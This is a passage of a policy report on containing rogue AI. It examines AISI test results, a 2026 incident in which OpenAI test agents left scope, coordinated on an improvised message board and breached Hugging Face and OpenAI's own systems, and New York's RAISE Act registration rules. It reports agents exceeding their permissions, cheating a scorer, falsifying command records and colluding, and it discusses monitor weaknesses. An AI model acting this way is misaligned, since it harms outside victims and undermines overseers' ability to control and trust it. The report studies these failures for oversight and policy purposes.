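In the range tests, AISI told the models to attack. It also tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attack targets that nobody had asked it to attack. The results concern supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people's systems rely on (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). In a simulation with OpenAI's protective filters switched off, GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

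AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated outside targets. It often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. AISI's main reservation is that the model may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result. After reading the records of the runs, AISI thought the model might attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

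The newer model did better in OpenAI's own tests. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that one simulation produced 34 serious warnings about GPT-6 Astra in 54,218 tasks, and 73 about GPT-5.6 Sol. Both sets of results could be right. AISI based its test on earlier incidents, which makes a known kind of failure easier to find but does not show how common it is in everyday work. OpenAI's figure is a better guide to frequency, though at that rate a million tasks would still produce more than 600 serious warnings. The warnings covered actions such as getting round a safeguard in a company's software, and most of these actions were far less harmful than a takeover by a rogue system.

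A rogue AI would be much harder to contain if it could copy itself onto other computers. AISI tests models for the skills this would take. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that success rates had risen from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. But according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, the models showed these skills only under tightly controlled conditions, and none tried to copy itself spontaneously.

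A success rate on separate skills also overstates the chance of doing the whole job. If copying took four independent steps and a model had a 60 per cent chance at each, it would complete all four about 13 per cent of the time. A model that could retry would do better, but real defenders would make every step harder.

The number of copies a rogue system makes matters as much as its chance of making one. If defenders have a 95 per cent chance of finding each copy, and each search is independent, they have less than a 1 per cent chance of finding all of a hundred copies. Rivals therefore have a much better chance of containing a rogue system before it spreads.

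### Finding flaws and repairing them

The same skills help defenders. In 2026 AISI's engineers spent two weeks using several leading models to search a test version of AISI's own research platform for mistakes. They found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The exercise had no comparison group, so it does not show how much the models added to what the engineers would have found alone. Anthropic says Mythos Preview is exceptionally good at finding flaws that people have overlooked, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*.

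Some AI systems can repair flaws as well as find them. DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. The competing systems worked without human help on widely used software in which the organisers had planted flaws. They found 54 of these and repaired 43, and also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Within hours, the systems proposed fixes for software already in use. But the competition only required systems to submit working repairs, and nobody had to install them.

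Installing the fix is often the slowest part of repairing a flaw. Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* examined flaws in the devices that connect company networks to the internet. Organisations fully repaired only about 54 per cent of these flaws during the year, and took a median of 32 days. These figures predate the strongest hacking models, and organisations may have sped up since. But Haigh now advises them to repair flaws within hours, so many would have to become much faster.

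Slow repair changes the result of Garfinkel and Dafoe's zero-day formula, which treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. Suppose instead that defenders repair only a share s of the flaws they find. With N flaws in total, of which the attacker finds A and the defender D, the attacker can expect to have

A × (N − s × D) / N

usable flaws. The table assumes 100 flaws and equal skill on both sides.

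| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders repair all they find | Usable flaws if defenders repair half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |

Better search on both sides eventually helps defenders only if they repair more than half of what they find. If they repair only half, every improvement in search helps the attacker. Verizon's figure of 54 per cent is barely above half.

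The formula leaves out several advantages that defenders have. A software company can search its code for flaws before release, when no attacker has seen it, and a company that runs its software on its own servers can repair it for every customer at once. Defenders can also repair the most dangerous flaws first. But publishing a repair tells attackers where the flaw was. If AI cuts the time attackers need to exploit the flaw from 20 days to one, an organisation that takes 32 days to install the repair is exposed for 31 days instead of 12, however quickly the flaw was found.

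The third assumption also covers biology, which has no equivalent of a software update. AISI reports that leading models far surpass PhD-level experts on its biology questions, on which the experts scored 38 per cent. Answering questions is much easier than doing laboratory work. AISI's tests of planning and correcting experiments show considerable progress, but they do not show a finished weapon being made. One protective measure is to train models without the most dangerous data. AISI found in October 2026 that this worked well for open-weight models of proteins but that further training might undo it, according to its list of publications.

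### Who gets the strongest tools first

Developers have started giving their strongest hacking models to selected defenders before anyone else. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview together with Project Glasswing, which ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* describes as a cybersecurity testing alliance with rival AI developers and other companies. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

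OpenAI's programme for defenders, Daybreak, grew to $1 billion when GPT-6 Astra came out, according to Plushcap's summary of the Socket article. It offers utilities, governments, non-profit organisations, community banks and open-source software maintainers subsidised access. At first, other users could use GPT-6 Astra's security skills only to review code and repair flaws. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, safeguards are needed because criminals could misuse the model and because the model itself could act without authorisation.

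Restricted release gives some defenders a head start but leaves many others out. Many defenders told Axios that leading models often refused their requests. *AI's alarming new skill* (Axios, 2026) recounts that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with American models but ran into safety restrictions. They instead used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A small hospital without such skilled engineers might not have known which other model to try.

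Corsi and colleagues make the general point that tight control over a model reduces misuse but also limits how widely defenders can use it, and that people without money, expertise or a good internet connection benefit least. They also expect defence to need more cooperation than attack. An attacker can act alone to exploit one weakness, while defenders have to agree on how to protect many systems that belong to different people.

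The head start is short, because open-weight models trail by only a few months. Haigh expects them to match Astra's hacking skills during 2027. An organisation that repairs flaws in 32 days could use those months well, but one that is outside the programme, or that leaves nearly half its flaws unrepaired, would gain little before facing the same attacks.

Restrictions may also fail before then. AISI's testers found a way round the safeguards of every system they examined, though it took several hours on newer models and only minutes on older ones. Through registration, a government would learn which company owns a restricted model, but the company would still decide who could use it unless the government had further powers or paid for access.

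### Whether rival AIs fail together

The value of rival AIs depends on whether they make different mistakes. Two leading models can have nearly equal scores and still fail at very different tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4 per cent of the time on AISI's expert hacking tasks, and Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent. If their failures were independent, at least one of them would succeed about 91 per cent of the time. If GPT-5.5 could do everything that Mythos Preview could, using both would be no better than using GPT-5.5 alone. AISI's averages do not show which case is closer to the truth.

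Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether different models make the same mistakes by comparing the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but larger and more accurate models had highly similar errors even when different companies had built them. These results weaken the assumption that a rival AI gives an independent second opinion, but the study used test questions and a task of sorting job applications, so it does not show that the models would overlook the same rogue system.

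Models from different companies can also misbehave in similar ways. AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic for cheating on its hacking tasks, and it defines cheating as using forbidden or out-of-scope actions to reach the goal. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five tried to cheat, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 per cent of tests and GPT-5.4 in about 14 per cent. A model that cheats on a test is not necessarily planning anything, and five models from two companies cannot represent the whole industry. But the result fits Demski's worry that AIs trained by similar methods may share the same flaws.

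AIs could also cooperate against people. In 2024, Motwani and colleagues found that models had little ability to pass hidden messages to one another, although GPT-4 was markedly better than earlier models. There is stronger evidence of open cooperation. In another AISI exercise, two of the seven models tested took malicious actions, in 10 of 122 runs. CyberScoop reports that agents sometimes worked together by leaving public notes for each other. They were trying to solve the task AISI had set, not conspiring against their makers, but the notes show that agents can coordinate without a private channel.

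Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, argue that tests of single models can miss such dangers, because agents that are safe on their own can form an unsafe group. They also warn that agents might coordinate in ways that look like ordinary conversation, so that a person reading every message would not notice. They admit that many of the threats they describe are not yet widely observed.

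The containment argument depends on AIs doing the opposite and exposing one another. AISI has tested systems that watch AI coding agents for sabotage, and in July it reported that the monitors inside leading AI companies still had unsolved problems. These monitors raise alarms because their makers built them to. A rival company's AI that came across a rogue system while doing other work would have no such instruction, so good results from monitors do not show that it would report the system.

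## What happened when AI agents broke out in 2026

Simulated attacks show what AI systems can do, but not how soon people would notice a real attack or who would stop it. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence on both questions because OpenAI, Hugging Face and two outside research groups have published detailed accounts of it. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation.

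The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a program through one specified weakness. OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an unreleased research model that it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its public products, but nobody asked either model to attack a real company.

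### Two months of warnings

The behaviour behind the attack appeared weeks earlier, according to OpenAI's August technical report. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file for a training exercise left a note in an internal store of software packages, asking other agents for the file. Other agents left notes too, and the store became an unintended message board. By 26 May agents had used the store to reach the internet without permission, and one of OpenAI's teams noticed at about that time. On the same day other agents used login credentials that strangers had left exposed online to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI found no evidence linking this to the July attack.

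On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the package store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the store as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue. The agents kept control for another week, until their traffic crashed the store on 4 July. While repairing it, staff discovered the takeover, took the store offline and revoked the agents' access. On 6 July they told JFrog, which makes the store's software, about the flaw, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt store came online, agents were on the internet again.

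According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The June alarm went off within a day, and staff found the right cause but misjudged how serious it was. OpenAI admits that in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. The containment argument assumes that defenders who notice a rogue system will stop it. In this case OpenAI owned the computers and had the legal right to switch the agents off, but still let them run.

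### From one agent to seven hundred

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a joint study with the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, covers the agents' activity from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 found a new message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 times.

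Many of these agents had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that got stuck looked for a way to cheat. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood (2026) says in a summary of the full report that they found a universal way to cheat within four hours.

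The agents could have submitted those answers and passed. But they had read the research paper describing ExploitGym, and they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI ran no such check. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool the scorer, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face did so hoping to learn how the scorer worked. METR's analysis of the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest hour found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it.

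On 10 July one agent found working credentials of Hugging Face users on the internet and posted them to the board. Shortly after 04:30 UTC on Saturday 11 July, agents extracted the first confidential data from Hugging Face's live systems. By 16:07 they were running their own commands there. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access to parts of several clusters (groups of machines that work as one).

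The number of attackers also grew quickly. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90 per cent of them soon took part. About 700 agents joined in total. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for its databases, internal network and staff messaging system.

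The agents took a little over three days to get from the open internet to Hugging Face's confidential data, but then less than a day to get administrator-level access. As in AISI's Zero Energy test, a company that waited until Monday morning to check its alerts would have been far too late.

The agents' own restraint partly determined what they did with their access. METR describes one agent that had a key it could have used to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It decided not to on ethical grounds, but kept exploring with stolen credentials. An agent that wanted to cause damage could have used the same key, since Hugging Face had not yet locked the agents out.

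### Who ended it

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysis ranked as the attack's main coordinators. METR thinks an outside process probably killed them, but does not know what it was. Activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Hugging Face also contacted Modal, a cloud company, because the agents were working from a machine that one of Modal's customers rented.

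AI did help the defenders. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains that the company uses a language model to sort security alerts and a combination of these signals revealed the intrusion. Its staff then had AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the usual days. When American models refused, the staff could switch to a Chinese one, which supports the optimists' case for having many developers.

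Still, AI played a smaller role here than the containment argument gives it. No rival developer's system spotted the agents or fought them. A language model helped Hugging Face notice and understand the attack, and Hugging Face then cut off the agents' access. Much of the attack had already ended for unexplained reasons, so it is impossible to say how well Hugging Face would have coped with all 700 agents on the Monday.

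### How OpenAI found its own agents

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data. For three more days, neither company realised that OpenAI's agents were the attackers.

On 19 July a monitoring tool warned OpenAI of unusual activity on its own systems. Staff investigating the warning found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on another company's service, and on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned it was responsible when it heard that Hugging Face had already revoked them. Hugging Face had also found the network name of OpenAI's package store in its own evidence. OpenAI announced its part in the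 attack on 21 July.

The alert on 19 July, at 12:03 UTC, concerned a new attack, this time on OpenAI itself. Agents running a different internal model had found keys left behind by the earlier attackers and used them to regain control of the package store. By 14:43 agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. At 16:48 one of them created a new administrator account. OpenAI's staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert.

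Switching everything off took much longer. OpenAI stopped all use of the research model on 25 July, but on 29 July it shut down another version from the same family that it had overlooked. It had taken nine days after identifying its agents to find every version running on its own computers. A rival company or police force trying to stop a rogue system would have to search other people's computers.

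### How long detection and disclosure took

The table lists four episodes separately, with days counted from the start of each. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI first described the message board publicly on 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference. It also described the two takeovers of its own systems there, so the public learned of those no later than that date.

| What the agents did | Began | Who noticed, and when | Public knew after | What ended it | Reported use of AI in the defence |
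|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set up a message board during training | 12 May | OpenAI staff, after about 14 days | 85 days | OpenAI rebuilt the store on 6 July, but agents had a new board by 8 July | None |
| Took over the package store | 26 June | OpenAI's monitoring tool, after 1 day; staff recognised the takeover after 9 days | At most 40 days | OpenAI took the store offline | None |
| Attacked Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, after about 2 days; OpenAI, after 9 days | 5 days; OpenAI's role, 10 days | Many agents stopped for unknown reasons, and Hugging Face locked out the rest | Sorting alerts and analysing logs |
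| Attacked OpenAI's wider systems | 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool, the same day | At most 17 days | OpenAI stopped the tests | None |

The public heard soonest about the attack on Hugging Face, the episode with an outside victim, because Hugging Face announced it. OpenAI had known about the message board for weeks but disclosed it only after that attack. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's systems in July, people outside the company might not have heard about any of these episodes.

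Early accounts were also incomplete. On 16 July Hugging Face reported that the intruders had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and said it was still assessing the damage. According to OpenAI's August report, the intruders took much more, including source code and dozens of keys for other companies' services. A government that relied on the first public notice would have underestimated the attack.

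### What optimists and critics can each claim

The optimists' strongest evidence is how little lasting damage the agents did. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts, and its published software was clean. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously while it worked out what it could do.

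OpenAI also argues that its usual protections would have made such an attack far less likely. In preliminary experiments after the incident, adding the instructions and software that surround its commercial coding product cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems to under 1 per cent of its earlier level. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. But a hundredfold cut matters less when agents share what they find. It would leave about seven of 700 attackers, and the attack on Hugging Face began with one agent that found credentials and posted them for the others. Those other agents would also have been more reluctant to join, so the protections would probably have lowered the risk of an attack, but by less than a hundredfold.

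OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring, which checks the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because many agents wrote openly about cheating. But a monitor is easier to design once the attack is known, and the staff who received the June alert did not stop the test. OpenAI has since told its teams to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. That rule addresses the June mistake more directly than better monitoring would.

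Critics can point out that people were late to understand what was happening, and that a simple engineering explanation fits the evidence poorly. The sandboxes were weak, as LeCun said, but the agents also went beyond their instructions. ExploitGym restricted each one to the specified weakness, and METR found agents writing that Hugging Face was outside their task before they attacked it. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI itself concluded that alignment had failed as much as security.

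The agents' modest aim also weakens the optimists' conclusion. The agents were trying to pass a test and made little effort to hide from people. They posted their plans on a board that OpenAI could read and explained their deceptions in their written reasoning. Hugging Face caught them within about two days, but that is little evidence of how long it would take to catch a system that was trying to take over and had every reason to stay hidden.

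Some of the agents were already hiding what they did, though from the scorer. METR found that in about 7 per cent of the agent records it examined, agents had faked commands, so the record showed one command while the agent ran another. All the fakes it found were small, obvious tests. Greenblatt adds that agents only rarely seemed to intend to deceive people, and that the most serious examples included a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a misleading description. But defenders investigating a rogue system depend on such records, and the agents had learned to falsify them within days.

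### Whether the other agents helped or resisted

Well-behaved agents on the message board mostly just refused to join in, though optimists expect such AIs to restrain badly behaved ones. METR quotes one agent that recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another wanted to email a dataset's owner to ask for access and first asked the board for permission, but the plan was dropped over ethical concerns. Neither agent stopped the hundreds that carried on.

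The agents also readily helped one another. They usually shared discoveries without asking for anything back, and some gave up their own chance of passing the test to gather information for the rest. One long-running agent coordinated much of the cheating research and sent around a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. The cooperation was far from smooth. Agents overwrote one another's work and set deadlines of 40 seconds for objections. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name on 13 July, agents began signing important messages with cryptographic keys. At least 19 published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages that day.

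The incident bears on the earlier dispute between Finnveden and Davidson over whether misaligned AIs could trust one another enough to act together. The agents built a way to verify who had sent a message less than five days after they started exchanging messages. But they had much in common. About 95 per cent of the attackers ran the same research model, the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate. AIs from rival companies would have less in common, so the incident is weak evidence that they would form an alliance. However, METR notes that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards.

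The investigation also tested another part of the optimists' assumption, that people can rely on one AI to judge another. METR's three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They could not read them all, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and its first account of the malicious code change did not make clear that the change was malicious. METR never caught it lying, but could not rule that out. Using a strong model from another company might have avoided part of this problem, which is an argument for having several developers.

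### Why tests are a special sample

The Hugging Face attack came from an unusual combination of impossible tasks, switched-off filters and models that rarely gave up. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they worked, and it had let some work far longer than its public products allow. The incident is therefore a poor basis for estimating how often an ordinary coding assistant will attack a stranger's computer.

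Testing is still one of the most likely places for a dangerous system to first appear, because developers test their newest models, often without the protections that customers get and sometimes long before outsiders know the models exist. The research model was never meant for release, so a containment plan that covers only released products would have missed it.

The published cases are also only a selection. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, and that Anthropic has reported agents escaping their sandboxes to cheat on tasks. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) covers Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. One of them, Mythos 5, had published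 a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. As at OpenAI, the attackers were models under test, and the public learned of the earliest problem only months later.

### What a register would have changed

A bare register of names and models would have changed almost nothing in these cases. The public already knew that OpenAI and Anthropic built advanced AI. A register that listed only released models would have left out the research model. One that covered models in training would have shown a model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI already sold. Nobody could have told from the research model's size that OpenAI had trained it for persistence or that it had learned to leave notes for other agents.

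A list of developers would not have helped Hugging Face find the culprit either, since OpenAI would have denied responsibility in good faith until 20 July. If the register had also included the network names of each developer's test systems and a security contact, Hugging Face could perhaps have recognised OpenAI's package store in its evidence and called the right person. By then the attack was over, but an earlier call might have led OpenAI to remove the keys that agents used against it on 19 July.

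### What a duty to report would have changed

A duty to report incidents could have done more, depending on what counted as an incident. Suppose a law required a report within three days. If the deadline ran from 5 July, when OpenAI's staff recognised the takeover of the package store, the report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face but a day after OpenAI restarted the tests. A one-day deadline would have fallen on 6 July, before the restart. If the law covered only harm to outsiders, the deadline would have run from 20 July at the earliest, when OpenAI learned of that harm, and OpenAI went public voluntarily the next day.

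A law that covered any unauthorised internet access would have given the earliest warning, at the end of May. It would also have produced many reports, and officials would have needed the staff and knowledge to recognise the few that mattered. OpenAI's own engineers had failed to do so even with full access to the systems.

Even a prompt report would not have stopped the tests by itself. Someone would have had to read it, understand what the message board meant, and persuade or order OpenAI to wait. Registration does not include the power to give such an order. The duty to report might still have helped indirectly, because staff who had to explain the June takeover to a government would probably have had to tell their own leaders about the message board first.

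Neither company seems to have had to wait for a government in July. Hugging Face told law enforcement and published its notice within days. OpenAI's report lists the companies it contacted but does not mention notifying a regulator, under California's reporting law or any other.

The outside investigation was voluntary as well. OpenAI chose the period to be investigated and agreed the questions with METR. Those questions did not cover the company's safeguards, its handling of the incident or its planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It stands by its findings, but acknowledges that some decisions about the text were affected by its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators. It has asked companies to log such incidents systematically and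 open the worst ones to independent researchers. OpenAI was not required to do as much as it did, and a company with more to hide could have refused.

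## What registers of AI developers collect and what they can do

From 1 January 2027, the largest AI developers operating in New York will have to register with the state. New York's register resembles the one the optimist has in mind, but the people who first proposed registering AI models wanted to help governments learn enough about AI to decide how to control it.

### The proposals

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield contributed to three successive proposals. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) published the earliest, *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4. They argued that governments knew only what AI companies chose to disclose, and that even the companies could only guess what their competitors were building.

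Under their plan, each country would register every model above a threshold slightly beyond GPT-4. Developers would tell a secure government office how large each model was, how they had trained it and on what data, and what it could do. The information would stay confidential, and the developers would keep the model itself. Anyone who used an unregistered model would break the law, so customers would have a reason to ask for proof of registration.

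Officials could then enforce existing laws more easily, such as export controls and restrictions on biological weapons, and learn enough to write better ones. Hadfield and colleagues also expect a register to expose bad actors. They accept that nearly everyone who registers will be harmless, but think a developer who avoids such a simple duty deserves a closer look. This works only if somebody knows the developer exists. Customers might notice an unregistered product, but a group that builds a model for its own use has no customers to notice it.

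*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) sets out a detailed plan for a register. A developer would file an entry before releasing a model to the public and check it twice a year. The entry would give the model's size, the computing power and data used to train it, its general design, its security measures, any test results, and how the developer monitors it after release. Developers would already have most of this information. The plan includes no licences or compulsory standards, and a company that failed to register would be fined a percentage of its annual turnover.

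McKernon and colleagues support their design with registers from other industries:

- American food facilities give the Food and Drug Administration their name, address, contact details and the kinds of food they handle.
- Chemical companies in the European Union register every substance that they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year, and supply safety data.
- American laboratories that handle certain dangerous pathogens and toxins disclose who has access to them and how they keep them secure.
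- The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps a register of products that contain nuclear material.

However, these registers come with stronger controls where the danger is greatest. The European Union requires special authorisation for the most worrying chemicals. American officials inspect the pathogen laboratories and run background checks on key staff, and the nuclear regulator regularly inspects manufacturers. The comparison is therefore a good argument for a register of AI models, but it is not evidence that a register would be enough.

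*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) explains the purpose of a register using the scholar James Scott's idea of legibility. A state can tax or regulate only what it can identify, which is why governments mapped land and made people adopt surnames. Hadfield would set the threshold for registration where the government's knowledge ends, whether or not the danger begins there. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is could still agree on a register, because the information would help settle their disagreement.

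Hadfield's register would also let the government halt a model's sale by suspending its entry, because business customers would have to check that the model was registered. The speed of this "off-switch" would depend on how often they checked. Hadfield suggests they might have to check each time they sent the model a request, in which case a suspension would take effect almost at once. A customer who checked once a month could go on using the model for weeks. Suspension would not delete an escaped copy, and Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads an open-weight model for its own use should have to check at all.

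If officials can suspend the right to sell a model because they think it dangerous, the register works partly as a licence, even though developers would not need approval to register. Anyone who wants registration without licensing would have to give up that power.

None of the three proposals treats a register as enough. The 2023 article calls it the first step and leaves open whether disclosure and audits will be all that governments need. McKernon and colleagues call it a foundation for further regulation. Hadfield thinks it could grow into whatever agencies the evidence shows are needed, and she doubts that normal legal methods can deal with AI that transforms the economy. The proposals are not independent, since Hadfield helped write all three and was an adviser to OpenAI when she wrote the first. All three would start with a register because nobody knows how large the danger is, whereas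 the optimist thinks a register is enough because rivals will contain the danger.

### Registers of AI agents

Hadfield also wants to register AI agents, which can carry out general instructions by themselves, for example by sending emails, signing contracts or running code. If an agent runs an online shop and breaks a contract, the customer needs to know whom to sue. Company law has long dealt with a similar problem by requiring a company to register the name and address of someone who will accept legal papers on its behalf, so a person with a claim does not have to track down the shareholders. Hadfield proposes that agents should also have a lasting public identity that leads to a responsible person or company. If legislators ever let agents own property and make contracts in their own names, the register would also record each agent's assets.

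Businesses would have to check an agent's registration before dealing with it, and the government could revoke the registration of one that broke the law. Unlike a list of developers, this would directly hinder a rogue AI, because an unregistered agent would find it harder to rent servers, open bank accounts or hire people.

A rogue agent might still steal another agent's identity, however, much as the agents that attacked Hugging Face used other people's credentials. A register of agents would also have to be enormous, whereas one of the leading developers might need only a dozen entries. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests alone.

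### What New York's law requires

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), the state opened its registration portal on 10 November. DIGIT, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, runs the portal and oversees the law.

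The law applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later rounds of training. It would take 100,000 chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, nearly twelve days to do that many. Only large developers have to register, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

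*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires a developer to give its name, its main address, its New York offices, its principal owners and three people whom officials can contact. The developer must renew this statement every two years, or sooner if the details change. It does not have to list its models, although the office can ask for more information. New York's register is therefore narrower than the proposals, which would register each model. It also covers only half of what the optimist means by registration, because officials learn who the developers are but not what they are building.

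Officials learn about the models through other duties in the same law. The table lists these duties separately from registration and is based on the bill text on the New York State Senate's website and a guide in the National Law Review.

| Duty | Who has it | Deadline | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2027, then every two years | $1,000 a day |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers | Review at least once a year | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
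| Send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use of models | Large frontier developers | Within 30 days of the end of each quarter | The same |
| Publish a report on each new model | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | On or before release | The same, but only for large developers |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | 72 hours | The same, but only for large developers |

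The first row, registration in the optimist's sense, is the least demanding. The second requires a company to explain how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and how it protects unreleased models from theft. Developers may remove trade secrets from what they publish, but they must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years.

The quarterly summaries are the part of the law most relevant to the hidden models discussed earlier, but they arrive slowly. If a company started using a dangerous new model internally on 1 January, its summary could reach the state as late as 30 April, 17 weeks later. The lead at the top of Epoch's index has typically lasted about seven weeks, so the world's strongest model could be replaced twice before officials read about the first one's risks.

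### What counts as an incident

New York defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Most of the definition covers events that have already harmed someone, such as a death or injury caused by a theft of model weights or a loss of control. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI's duty to report it would probably have depended on whether it met that last condition.

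The 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to have reasonable grounds for believing so, which means it cannot safely wait for a long investigation to end. But the deadline depends on when the developer learns of the incident, however long ago it began. A developer that took nine days to recognise its own agents, as OpenAI did in July, would have until the twelfth day to report. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report suspected incidents.

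These reports are exempt from New York's freedom-of-information law. The office can share them with other government bodies but is not legally required to warn rival developers or likely victims. A report that only officials see helps rivals and defenders only if those officials warn them. The office can add rules on sharing and publishing such information.

### The penalty for staying off the register

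The section on registration forbids a large developer to build, release or run a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a statement and paid its share of the office's costs. This resembles a licensing rule, but the law gives the office no power to reject a statement because it considers the developer unsafe, so a company that files accurately and pays does not need anyone's approval.

A developer that refuses to file faces a fine of $1,000 a day after a hearing. That comes to $365,000 a year, or about 0.07 per cent of the revenue of a company that only just qualifies as large. A fine of 1 per cent of revenue, in the style of McKernon and colleagues, would cost the same company $5 million. The attorney general's larger fines might also apply, since they cover any failure to submit a document the law requires. A state spokesperson declined to explain how enforcement against unregistered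 companies would work, according to The Paypers.

New York also does not require customers to check whether a developer has registered. In Hadfield's design, that requirement would give a register most of its power. Without it, officials cannot cut off an unregistered developer's sales by warning its customers.

The law does support the optimist's claim that registration is cheap. If DIGIT cost $10 million a year and ten large developers split the bill equally, each would pay $1 million, or 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest of them. Smaller developers would pay nothing.

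### How other governments do it

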